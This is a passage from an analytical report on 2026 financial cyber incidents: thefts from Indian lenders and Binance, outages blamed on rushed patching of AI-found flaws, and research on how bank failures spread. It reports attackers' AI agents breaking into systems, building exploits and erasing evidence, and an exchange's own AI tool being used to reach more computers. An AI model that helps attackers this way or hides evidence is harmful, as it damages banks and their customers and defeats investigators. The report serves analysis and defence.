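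The Hindi newspaper Jagran reports that twelve lenders in the Delhi area lost over ₹65 crore in three months. The average loss was about ₹5.4 crore, or a little under $600,000, far more than an automated attack costs. Jagran adds that these criminals used to target ordinary people. Cheap attacks could explain this pattern by making small, poorly defended firms worth attacking, but so could a gang's discovery of a reliable way to cash out.

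India's central bank responded to the attacks by asking banks for proof that they were following its existing security rules, as VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026) reported on 30 October.

### Payments that looked legitimate

In mid-November, CERT-In described another kind of attack, in which intruders changed business records or approval rights and then let the ordinary payment process run. These attacks had led to unauthorised payments at banks and other financial firms, at technology companies that support government-linked payments, and on platforms that pay suppliers and business partners.

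In a hypothetical case, an intruder changes the account number that a firm has on file for a supplier it pays every month. The intruder doesn't have to break into the payment system. When the next invoice arrives, a manager approves it and the firm's own software sends the money to the thief. These steps are routine for the firm, so they trigger no alarm. CERT-In said the attackers had benefited from gaps in how firms independently verify payments and review changes to their records.

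A patch does little about this once the intruder is inside, because the payment software is working as intended. The attackers evidently learned how particular companies approve payments, a step that the controlled tests leave out. CERT-In called the attacks AI-assisted, but the methods it listed would all work without AI, so it is uncertain how much AI helped. CERT-In did not disclose the victims' losses or name a culprit.

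The same advisory separately reports that CERT-In found attackers using groups of AI agents while it was looking for intruders in company, technology, government, academic and research networks. The agents surveyed systems, changed their methods when something failed and quickly built exploits for known flaws, partly by studying patches. After every patch, attackers race to exploit the flaw before users install the fix, and this national agency reports that they are using AI to do it. The agency doesn't say how many attacks succeeded this way or link the finding to the altered payments.

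### How the attackers got in

| Case | Reported loss | Route in | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, October | $6.34 billion | Deceived staff, then stolen credentials | The exchange's own AI tool helped the hackers reach two more computers |
| Indian lenders and payment firms, autumn | Over ₹300 crore (roughly $30 million) | Known unpatched flaws and badly configured servers | Agents broke in, moved money and erased evidence |
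| Altered payment records in India, reported in November | Not disclosed | Initial entry not disclosed; some payments ran through suppliers' systems | Unspecified help |

Attacks that deceived staff caused more than 99 percent of the disclosed losses, but only because one theft was about 200 times larger than all the others combined. The pattern is different by number of victims, because twelve lenders in one region lost money in three months and attackers probably got into many of them through weak servers.

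On the published evidence, none of these attacks depended on AI finding a vulnerability, but confidence in that conclusion varies by case. It is fairly high for Binance, because the known steps are enough to explain the theft without a new flaw. I4C's description of the Indian campaign points to flaws that already had patches, but an advisory summarising many break-ins could easily omit an exception. Nobody outside the investigation can say much about the third case, because the published account begins after the intruders were inside.

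Attackers do use flaws that AI has found, such as the Ghost flaw and November's Outlook flaw. In both cases, the AI discovery on record was made by someone trying to get the flaw fixed, and neither case involves a reported theft from a bank. It would be more serious if an attacker used AI to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software and then stole money through it, but the three thefts here provide no example of this.

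The Indian campaign suggests that attackers may not need to find new flaws yet. If lenders leave known flaws open, an attacker gains more from quickly trying those on many firms than from paying to search for new ones. That should change as the easy targets get patched or run out of money to steal, but the public records show little sign that patching is speeding up.

### Why these accounts can mislead

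Attackers don't disclose their tools, so AI could have contributed to many attacks that nobody connects with it. The Binance hackers destroyed their tools, and I4C says the Indian attackers used AI agents to erase evidence, among other tasks. Even with complete logs, investigators might not be able to tell whether a person or a model found the flaw, because the exploit looks much the same to the target either way.

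Employees can also have reasons to keep quiet, which can leave gaps in a company's incident report. Segal notes that someone who runs a malicious file during a job interview, perhaps on a work laptop, has to admit to job hunting in order to report it. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance, but expects companies to get late and incomplete reports unless they promise in advance not to punish anyone for such an incident.

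Companies also have a reason to blame AI for a theft, because doing so makes the theft look more like a change in the world and less like their own mistake. On the day Binance published its account of the fake interview and the tampered tool, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quoted Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, telling Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". Binance's account gives little evidence that AI made this theft easier, though Zhao may well be right in general.

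Some commentators blamed AI for the theft before Binance had explained what happened. On 30 October, four days before that explanation, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, quoted a warning that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, made the more careful claim that AI will soon make such thefts worse. Landymore (2026) gives another explanation in its headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means letting AI write software with little checking, and the Reuters story on Binance's findings doesn't mention it.

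Ordinary automation is easy to mistake for AI. After the theft, the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic watched the money pass through about 12,000 wallets, with a new one every 25 seconds. At that rate the process takes about three and a half days, so it must have run almost without a break from the night of the theft. But Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought it was probably automation under human supervision, not an AI agent. Barnhart adds that TraderTraitor usually sells stolen funds quickly to Chinese money launderers. If it did so here, the software may not have belonged to the hackers.

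Incident databases can add to the confusion. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Surge in India's Finance and Healthcare Sectors* (2026) classes a news story about a general rise in attacks as an AI incident because, according to its AI-written explanation, AI had directly caused harm. The entry describes a trend across two industries, so counting it as one attack, or as independent confirmation of the news story, would be a mistake.

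A social media thread from late October, reposted by Mark (2026) in *Hackers are targeting banks across 7 countries*, claimed that hackers were attacking banks in seven countries at the same time. Its seven items include one for Latin America as a whole, one for cryptocurrency and one that is only a regulator's warning. The thefts in India and at the crypto platform Bitget did happen. Bitget blamed North Korean hackers and put its loss at more than $387 million. But the thread gives no evidence that the same people, tools or flaws connected the seven items, so it doesn't establish a coordinated attack on the world's banks.

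Large losses aren't good evidence of AI either, because they were growing before the 2026 models existed. Greig cites figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis in which the average reported loss per North Korean attack on crypto firms rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. The Binance theft may have raised the 2026 figure, but the Bybit theft was already enormous in 2025. Attack speed is a better place to look for the effect of AI. CERT-In claims that attacks now take hours instead of days, and firms can test this by checking their own logs for the time between the first break-in and the money leaving.

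## The November 2026 outages and the rush to patch

Between 12 and 18 November 2026, serious outages hit Microsoft's email service, the US aviation authority, several large American banks, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple. Bank executives and the NSA privately told Congress that rushed patches for AI-found flaws had caused the outages. If they are right, AI that finds flaws has already led to people losing access to their money without any attack. But the explanation fits some of these outages much better than others.

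### A day without email

Microsoft 365 is a package of email, chat and document services that many offices subscribe to. The outage began at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November, late morning in New York, and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Some users got service back sooner. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026), a first-person account, describes email returning after nearly 18 hours.

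People in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026). Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) puts the number of affected accounts in the millions, including some at government agencies. Most users couldn't open their mailboxes, but Teams, the chat and meeting service, kept working for most people. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that no email was lost, because Microsoft gave incoming messages extra time to arrive.

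Microsoft sent customers a preliminary report on 15 November and a final one on 20 November, so the causes of this outage are much clearer than those of the others. The problem was in the gateway, a set of servers that connections to Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, must pass through. In July, Microsoft updated these servers to fix an earlier problem. It released the update gradually over several weeks, and the servers then ran without trouble for more than three months.

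The update contained a defect that only mattered under heavy load. Processes on a server could hold each other up by trying to use the same locked resource at once, a problem called lock contention. This used up the server's processing power and memory, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft missed the defect because it had run its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores.

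Three conditions then coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, a problem with Teams caused its traffic to move automatically onto the gateway that Exchange Online uses, and a few servers began to fail. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Then American offices reached their busiest hours. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. Microsoft says the gateway could normally have handled all three conditions together.

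An example with invented numbers shows how the defect changed that. Suppose 100 servers each run at 60 percent of capacity. With 14 missing, the other 86 run at about 70 percent, and if Teams adds a tenth to the traffic, they run at about 77 percent. Servers without the defect can handle this. But if the defect makes servers lock up at 75 percent, they start to fail, and each failure adds to the load on the rest. Once 20 more have stopped, the remaining 66 must run at 100 percent, which would put even servers without the defect at their limit.

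Microsoft's traffic management normally protects users by sending them from a stalled server to a working one. Roughly speaking, it spread the failure here by passing the overload along. More than 80 percent of the gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours. If all the traffic had kept arriving, each remaining server would have faced over five times its normal share. Microsoft keeps groups of servers separate so that a failure in one region doesn't reach the others, but another fault stopped that from working. Exchange Online was also too big to move to Microsoft's second gateway.

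Recovery was slow for related reasons. Engineers took about three hours to establish that total traffic had not grown and that the servers were overloaded because so many others were out of service. When they restarted a server, the waiting traffic overwhelmed it again. Their usual tools for undoing a recent change couldn't quickly undo one from July. They wrote an update that restored the earlier code and began installing it at 07:20 UTC on Friday, 15 hours after the outage began. *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026) describes how they took groups of servers offline, updated and restarted them, and gradually returned them to service.

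### Whether the July update was a security fix

The gateway update came out in the same month that Microsoft fixed 570 flaws. *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company credited the surge in fixes to AI-aided discovery. If the gateway update was one of these patches, an AI-found flaw may have led indirectly to the largest of the November outages.

There is no good evidence that the July update was part of the rush to patch. Microsoft told customers only that it fixed "a previous issue", which could mean a vulnerability but could equally mean slow connections or crashes. Microsoft built the update for its gateway servers, and it says the defect was not in the standard version of Windows. The July patches that Krebs describes were for Windows and other software that customers run, so the gateway update was probably separate work, and most likely an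 ordinary reliability fix.

Even if it was a security fix, it is a poor example of a rushed one. Microsoft tested it under load, though on the wrong machines, and released it over several weeks. Problems had months to appear before November.

The planned maintenance is another possible link to patching. Maintenance often includes installing patches, so some of the missing 14 percent of capacity may have been out of service for that reason. This is a guess, and according to Microsoft, the lost capacity would have been harmless without the defect.

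### Flights, banks, the NSA and Apple

On 13 November, while Microsoft was still restoring email, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all flights in the United States from taking off. The halt lasted for hours, according to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026). Officials said that replacing old copper wire with fibre-optic cable at an FAA facility in Arkansas had flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system, ABC News reports in *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). ABC News also links the halt to the installation of routers (devices that direct data between networks) and says the FAA then suspended that work.

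In both the FAA and Microsoft outages, equipment received more traffic than it could handle after a change elsewhere. The FAA's outage followed directly from its work on the network, while Microsoft's defect had been there for months. The stated purpose of the FAA's work was to replace old equipment. Nothing in the officials' account involves a vulnerability or a patch, and a faster line can overwhelm an old machine even if nobody has ever looked for flaws in it.

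The following week, technical problems at JPMorgan Chase caused online delays at several other major banks. Customers of Chase, its retail bank, had trouble accessing their money. The bank blamed a "software bug", which could have been a faulty patch. Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages the same week. Public accounts are vague about how long the outages lasted and how many customers they affected, so they are hard to compare with Microsoft's.

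Bank of America gave the most specific explanation. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed the recent banking problems on real-time patching in response to AI and assured customers that their money was safe, according to Betz (2026) in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.

The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, lost its internal network for classified information early that week. Apple's iCloud storage, Apple Pay and App Store also failed. Apple said "an internal update" had caused that morning's outages and that many of its systems were working again. That description could refer to a security patch or a new feature.

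Tangermann also lists a system failure at United Airlines in November that delayed and cancelled flights, without giving a cause.

### How well the patching explanation fits

The claim that patches caused the outages comes mainly from a Washington Sun report by Jeff Stein, who spoke to three people familiar with private briefings that Wall Street executives and the NSA gave members of Congress. According to Stanciuc's summary, banks and agencies had used AI models to find flaws in their own systems. They knew that attackers had similar tools, so they hurried to install fixes, which temporarily overwhelmed the systems. A congressional official told the newspaper that the number of patches was "more than the system was designed for".

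A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Fortune that badly implemented patches were linked to the NSA outage and the banking outages. In the same article, *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, attributed "some of the recent outages" to a "deluge of patches". His company was one of the first to get Mythos Preview and sees many customers' networks, but it also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security products.

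Warner's office may have learned about the patches from the same bank executives and NSA officials whose conversations the Sun's sources described. If so, the office's account and the Sun's count as one piece of evidence. Moynihan's statement is more useful because it is on the record and he can find out what happened at one of the affected banks.

Executives also have a reason to prefer this explanation, since a bank that broke something while protecting its customers looks better than one that made an ordinary mistake. But regulators may then ask why the bank didn't test its patches properly.

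| Outage | What stopped | Stated cause | Link to AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Most access to email for nearly 24 hours | Defect in a July update, exposed by heavy load | Not established, and the update was not rushed |
| FAA | All US departures for hours | Cable work that overwhelmed an older system | None in the officials' account |
| JPMorgan Chase | Online banking, with delays at other banks | "Software bug" | Plausible; claimed for the banks as a group |
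| Bank of America | Banking services | Real-time patching in response to AI | Chief executive's public statement |
| Wells Fargo | Banking services | Only the general explanation for the banks | Plausible; claimed for the banks as a group |
| NSA | Internal classified network | Rushed patches, according to people briefed on private talks | Claimed by those people and Warner's office |
| Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and App Store | "An internal update" | Possible, but Apple's statement does not mention one |

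The explanation is least convincing for Microsoft and the FAA, where the public knows most about what went wrong. It is more convincing for the banks and the NSA, where outsiders can check very little. Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, complained to ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything", which is reasonable about the banks but unfair to Microsoft.

The banks could settle much of this, because large banks normally log each change to their systems, including when and why staff made it. An investigator could check whether a bank installed a security patch shortly before each outage, whether removing the patch restored service, and whether an AI model had found the flaw that the patch fixed. A bank may well have been hurrying to patch flaws that people had found, in which case AI contributed only by making everyone more anxious.

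If the banks are right, an AI model found a flaw, people decided how quickly to fix it, and the fix or the way they installed it stopped the system. Headlines that say AI caused the outages leave out the last two steps, where people could have made different decisions.

### Official denials of an attack

Several outages in a week raised fears of a cyberattack, partly because explanations came slowly. On the first day, Microsoft could say only that servers were failing health checks, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft 365 Outage Disrupts Outlook, Exchange Online and Teams* (2026).

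On 18 November, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said they had different causes and involved neither criminals nor a hostile country. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, was "98 percent" certain there had been no cyberattack and blamed new technology running on top of very old computers. None of the organisations involved had called its outage an attack.

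The denial is easiest to believe for Microsoft, because its account needs no intruder to explain how the failure spread or why recovery was slow. For the NSA, the public has to rely on officials who might keep an attack on a classified network secret. Still, an attack on all these organisations would probably have left similar traces in several of them, and their security teams would all have had to miss the attack or keep quiet about it.

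Separate outages can still share a cause. Suppose failures of this size normally happen independently, once a week on average. The chance of five or more in a given week would be about 0.4 percent. If rushed changes doubled the average rate, that chance would rise to about 5 percent. The once-a-week rate is invented, and journalists probably paid more attention to later outages because email had just failed. But a cluster like this is some evidence that many organisations were under the same pressure, which could be the rush to patch, even if nobody coordinated anything.

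The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and private experts to study major security incidents and publish what they learned, might have investigated the outages. Its 2024 review of an earlier break-in to Exchange Online was highly critical of Microsoft. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, and its seats were vacant during the November 2026 outages. Even with members, the board might not have taken up outages that nobody called attacks, because it studied security incidents. Without it, the public depends on whatever each company chooses to publish, and so far only Microsoft has published a detailed report.

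### Why a rush of patches breaks things

A security update had caused a much larger failure two years earlier. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its Falcon program, which watches computers for signs of attack. The file referred to a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, so when it tried to read the missing value, the whole computer crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but they included many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

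CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed machines couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, which took days in some places. The company had sent the file to customers everywhere at about the same time. Sending it to a small group first would probably have caught the mistake, because the crashes were immediate. The same precaution did not help Microsoft in 2026, because its defect stayed hidden until a busy day months later.

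A single bad file was enough to cause an outage in 2024, and a bank that installs more patches is more likely to get a bad one. Suppose a bank makes 50 changes a month and each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage in a month is about 5 percent. If the bank makes eight times as many changes, which roughly matches the growth in Microsoft's monthly fixes over the year to October, the chance rises to 33 percent.

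This assumes that the bank still tests each change equally well. If it has the same testers and hours, each change gets an eighth of the testing time. If the risk per change then rises eightfold, the monthly chance of an outage reaches 96 percent. A bank's real workload grows more slowly than the number of fixes, but Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Fortune that teams don't always have time to test every update fully.

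Changes can also interfere with each other, so a patch that works alone may fail when installed with another. Fifty changes form 1,225 possible pairs, and 400 form 79,800. Most pairs are unrelated, but nobody can test them all. Installing changes in small groups, with time to monitor each group, reduces the number that arrive together, but urgent patching doesn't leave time for this.

Old systems make these problems harder to predict because other programs may depend on their bugs. Suppose a payment program has always accepted customer names longer than its official limit, and this turns out to be a vulnerability. The patch makes it reject those names, as intended. But an older program elsewhere in the bank has been sending overlong names every night for twenty years, and its payments now fail. Nobody wrote down that the older program relied on the bug, and the person who knew may have retired.

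AI is better at finding a flaw than at knowing which older programs a patch will affect. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Fortune that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch would affect. A model could in principle trace those connections if it could read all the bank's code, but some run through suppliers' systems that the bank can't inspect.

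Installing patches also uses capacity. Machines must download the update and often restart, and while they are off, other machines take over their work. When they return, they receive all the waiting connection requests at once. The congressional official's remark about the system's design may refer to this kind of overload, which would fit the claim that the fixes "temporarily overwhelmed" systems better than a faulty patch would. Microsoft's recovery shows how hard such an overload can be to clear, whatever caused it.

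After an outage begins, the staff have to find out which change caused it. If they made one change the night before, they can remove it. If they made 40, they can remove half, see whether the problem goes away, and keep halving the remaining candidates, which takes five or six rounds. At an hour per round, that could be most of a working day. Removing all 40 is quicker, but it reopens every flaw the patches closed, and neither method finds a defect that was introduced three months earlier.

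Steinhauer doesn't think the outages make it wrong for organisations to hurry. He compares patching to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than a collapse, and expects the number of patches to fall once people have fixed the underlying problems. The comparison is fair for a single serious flaw. Suppose patching tonight carries a 1 percent chance of a $10 million outage. Waiting a week to test the patch would remove that risk, for an expected saving of $100,000. But if a break-in would cost $500 million, waiting is worse if it raises the chance of a break-in by more than 1 in 5,000.

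The case for patching quickly is much weaker for the hundredth patch of the month. Attackers never use most published flaws, so waiting often adds less risk than it seems to. Each extra patch also makes the others harder to test and undo. A bank that treats every flaw as an emergency can make a sensible decision about each one and still end up with a total risk of outages that it would never have accepted.

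## How a failure at one bank could spread through the financial system

When JPMorgan Chase's systems failed in November, several other banks had delays. Banks rely on each other's payments, buy from the same suppliers and need their customers' trust, so a failure at one can spread to others that weren't attacked. Economists have studied how far such failures might spread, mostly before the 2026 AI models existed. Much of their evidence comes from simulations, because most attacks on the financial system have lasted only hours.

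### A bank that can receive but not send

Banks settle large payments with reserves, the money they keep in accounts at the central bank. On Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for these payments, a payment happens when the sender's instruction arrives, without any action by the receiving bank. A bank whose computers are down can therefore keep receiving money while sending none.

In a simple example, four banks, A, B, C and D, have $12 billion of reserves each. On a normal day, A pays each of the others $10 billion and each of them pays A $10 billion, so every bank ends the day with $12 billion. Then hackers stop A from sending payments. The other three pay A as usual on the first day, which leaves them with $2 billion each. On the second day, each owes A another $10 billion and has to borrow $8 billion. In the table, the central bank lends them whatever they need.

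| End of day | Reserves at A | Reserves at B, C and D together | Central bank loans so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | $12 billion | $36 billion | 0 |
| 1 | $42 billion | $6 billion | 0 |
| 2 | $72 billion | 0 | $24 billion |
| 3 | $102 billion | 0 | $54 billion |
| 5 | $162 billion | 0 | $114 billion |

After five days, all the cash is at Bank A, the only bank that can't use it, even though nobody has stolen anything. The other banks could protect themselves by stopping payments to A, but they would have to know that A was in trouble, and A's customers would then not receive money they were due.

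Suppose B also owes C $10 billion, C owes D the same, and D owes B the same. Normally one payment provides the cash for the next. If each bank now holds on to its last $2 billion until the money it is owed arrives, none of them pays, even though the debts cancel out. Economists call holding on to cash in this way liquidity hoarding.

### The New York Fed's simulation

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) simulated such an attack in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, using 2018 records from Fedwire, which carried about $2.8 trillion a day that year. For each day, they removed every payment sent by one of the five most active banks, left all other payments unchanged and recalculated each bank's end-of-day reserves. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves were more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days.

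On average, the attack impaired only 6 percent of the other banks, but those banks held 38 percent of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's own. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), gives an average of 31 percent of the network instead of 38 percent. The share is large because the five banks send nearly half of all Fedwire payments by value, many of them to other very large banks.

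A bank can count as impaired without being in serious trouble. For example, a bank whose reserves average $100 billion with a standard deviation of $5 billion counts as impaired at $89 billion, though it could still pay a great many bills. The 38 percent figure is better evidence of how widely the effects of missing payments would spread than of how many banks would fail. The risk grows if the attack continues, because the average shortfall rose from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion by the fifth.

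In another version of the analysis, a bank stopped sending payments for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceeded its incoming ones by more than they had at any moment in 2018. This hoarding added only about 1 percent to the number of impaired banks, but banks that nobody had attacked held back payments worth, on average, three quarters of a day's US GDP. Most of these were transfers between banks, which may be easier to handle through backup systems than payments from firms to their suppliers.

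An ordinary computer failure happens on a more or less random day, but an attacker can choose a day when the damage would be greater. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the impact was about 11 percent greater than average on predictably busy days, 25 percent greater on days when the targeted bank had unusually large payments to make, and 63 percent greater on the worst possible day. An intruder who spent months inside a bank might learn enough to choose a day with large payments, but would also need to know about other banks' accounts to find the worst day. In a follow-up, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) argue that cyber risk, unlike bad weather, can't be treated as independent of financial conditions, because attackers choose their targets and timing.

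The payments in this study are real, but the attack and the banks' reactions are assumed. In this scenario, the attacked bank sends no payments all day, not even by hand, and the central bank does not step in. Both assumptions probably make the results worse than those of a real attack of the same size.

### A real attack on a shared supplier

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, by Kotidis and Schreft (2023), measures the effects of a real attack, lasting several days, on a major technology company that some American banks used to send payments. The study does not name the company or give the date of the attack. When the company discovered the intruders, it took its systems offline, and its client banks all lost their usual connection to Fedwire at once.

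The researchers compared these banks with others that did not use the supplier. On the first and worst day, these banks sent 33 percent fewer payments than they otherwise would have, and the value of their payments fell by 46 percent. The attack disrupted only 0.32 percent of all Fedwire payments.

It would have disrupted 0.7 percent if the clients had not switched to slower, more manual ways of sending payments. The switch did not go smoothly because staff needed prior authorisation and had to prove their identity. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening to give the clients more time, and the clients sent their larger payments later in the day.

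Banks that did not use the supplier still received less money than usual and had to make up the shortfall. Smaller ones tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve, larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the very largest used their own reserves. These measures, along with making payments late into the evening, mostly kept the shortage from spreading to a further set of banks. The journal version, *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025), adds that large banks coped better.

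This is the best evidence that fallbacks and central bank lending work, but the attack was small compared with the one in the simulation. Each of the five most active banks sends about a tenth of Fedwire payments on average, roughly fourteen times the clients' combined 0.7 percent. If one of those banks managed to send the same proportion of its payments by hand as the clients did, more than 4 percent of the system's payments would still be missing.

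The failure of a supplier that serves several large banks could do more damage than an attack on one bank. Eisenbach and colleagues used confidential client lists to simulate the failure of a company that manages data and systems for large and medium-sized banks. On average, the failure impaired banks holding 60 percent of assets. That figure appears to include the supplier's own clients, so it isn't directly comparable with the 38 percent for an attack on one bank.

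Real supplier failures have so far been milder than this. Kotidis and Schreft note that a January 2023 attack on ION Trading UK, which provides trading software, forced several European and American banks and brokers to process trades by hand. Processing by hand was slow and inconvenient, but the financial system continued to function.

### Customers who withdraw their money

In an ordinary bank run, customers fear that the bank will run out of money, whereas in a cyber run they fear losing access to their money, even though the bank may have plenty. In *Cyber Runs* (2019), Duffie and Younger worry most about wholesale depositors, such as companies and investment funds with very large accounts. A company that has to pay 10,000 employees on Friday can't wait until Monday to find out whether its bank's computers work. It might also move its money out of a bank that nobody has attacked, in case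 that bank is next.

One study examined twelve large American financial institutions that together held more than $2.8 trillion in wholesale deposits in late 2018. The institutions could quickly turn enough assets into cash to cover 78 percent of these deposits. The study then modelled an average large bank in three scenarios. Over 30 days, wholesale depositors withdrew about 24 percent of their money in the scenario that matched existing regulations, 50 percent in a bad cyber run and 75 percent in a severe one.

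The bank easily survived the first two. In the severe run, it was moderately short of cash at times. It had enough assets in total but couldn't sell them as fast as customers withdrew their money, though it could probably have borrowed against them instead. Banks that specialise in holding securities for investors looked weaker, since their liquid assets covered only about half of their wholesale deposits.

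Duffie and Younger use real balance sheets but guess the withdrawal rates, and they call their scenarios "purely illustrative". Younger also worked for JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks in the sample. Their conclusion that big banks can survive a cyber run seems reasonable for 2018, but relying on it today would require repeating the calculation with current figures.

Eisenbach and colleagues point out that an attack can also weaken customers' incentive to run on a bank. Customers normally hurry to withdraw their money because those who arrive first get paid, but arriving first doesn't help if the bank's payment system is down. They might still withdraw money from parts of the bank that work, or from other banks.

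A run can start without anyone breaking into a bank's computers. In June 2014, customers rushed to withdraw money from a large Bulgarian bank after fraudulent emails claimed it was short of cash, according to an account that Duffie and Younger quote. The authorities were already dealing with another troubled bank, which presumably made the emails more believable.

Payments may break down even if every bank survives. Duffie and Younger expect many depositors to move their money into money market funds, which hold safe short-term debt. These funds could probably take in that much money, but they are not connected to the payment system and couldn't handle a country's payroll. Duffie and Younger suggest a simple emergency payment bank that the authorities could activate for important financial firms.

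### Records that are wrong

Everyone at a bank notices when it loses access to its ledger. But if an intruder quietly changes the ledger, the system keeps running and the bank keeps paying people according to false records.

Backups may not be enough to repair altered account records. Suppose an intruder starts changing balances on 1 March and the bank notices on 21 March. Twenty nightly backups now contain errors. Restoring the last clean copy would erase the records of twenty days of genuine wages, bills and card payments. If the bank handles five million transactions a day, staff would have to recover or check 100 million of them. Other banks have records of some, so the bank could rebuild its ledger, but customers would not know how much money they had until it finished.

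Twenty days may be optimistic. Eisenbach and colleagues cite a survey in which financial firms took more than half a year on average to identify a breach, though few of those breaches would have involved altered balances. Sheltered Harbor, an industry programme that protects copies of account data, covered about 70 percent of American deposit accounts in 2019, according to Duffie and Younger. These copies are very useful if an attacker erases the original data, but less useful if the copied balances were already wrong.

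Central bank loans don't help much here either, because the bank lacks reliable information, not cash. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that authorities might have to declare a bank holiday to give staff time to repair the records. That would stop the bank making further mistaken payments, but it would also confirm customers' fears.

None of the events these researchers describe is a well-documented case of an attack corrupting a large bank's ledger in this way. The claim that such an attack would be worse than an outage is based on exercises and on fairly convincing reasoning about how banks work.

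### What the stress tests found

In 2022 the Bank of England asked firms to work through an attack on the data behind retail payments. In its scenario, an insider helped an attacker change payee details at two firms at once (Financial Institutions News, 2023). A firm in that position can keep paying and send some money to thieves, or stop and leave honest customers unpaid. The Bank stressed that firms need plans for rerouting payments and should consider how their decisions affect others. The test had no pass mark and was a desktop exercise, so it examined firms' plans rather than their computers, according to the Bank's *Thematic findings 2022 cyber stress test*.

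A second British test, in 2024, covered the settlement of wholesale transactions, the large payments and trades between financial firms. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* lists its three versions as a suspected attack, a confirmed one and a longer one. The firms modelled the effects on themselves well but did not fully understand how their decisions could destabilise the wider system. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that wholesale payment services can be too complex and customised for a client to move to another provider. The manual fallbacks in Kotidis and Schreft's study might therefore help some of the largest customers much less.

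The European Central Bank also tested 109 banks in 2024. It told them to assume that all their preventive measures had failed and that an attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. The banks had to show that they could activate recovery plans and restore backed-up data, according to The Paypers' *ECB cyber resilience stress test reveals banks' strengths and gaps*. Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement* reports that supervisors examined 28 of the banks more closely and concluded that there was "room for improvement".

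These exercises help find gaps in plans, but they provide almost no evidence about how likely an attack is, because each one begins after the attacker has succeeded and the published findings contain few numbers.

### Scenarios for AI-assisted attacks

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) looks for threats to the European Union's financial system as a whole. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes three ways attackers might use the new models.

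In the mildest scenario, criminals attack small banks, lenders and crypto firms. Some crypto firms go bankrupt, and the authorities have to take over one bank. Customers move their savings from small banks to large ones, and small banks have to pay more to borrow. The financial system as a whole keeps working. The thefts from small Indian lenders resemble this scenario, though India's problems have not gone that far.

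In another scenario, foreign intelligence services hide inside large European banks and central banks. Payments continue normally, but the spies steal secrets for years, which helps foreign competitors win business.

In the worst scenario, a hostile state obtains an advanced model and uses it to break into payment and settlement systems. The state disrupts them all at once, spreads false information to frighten the public, and leaks the model so that criminals can join in. The financial system suffers severe long-term damage.

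The ESRB says that none of the scenarios indicates how likely the events are. In the worst one, it assumes that the backup arrangements fail and that European institutions have no comparable model to defend themselves with. This is useful for considering what a bank would do in that situation, but it is not evidence that backups would fail.

The authorities also disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term. The Bank of England considers it unclear which side gains more, although it expects more frequent software updates and some disruption from them, as Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. Both views are expert judgements, and the public records of attacks since April fit the Bank of England's view somewhat better.

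### What AI changes

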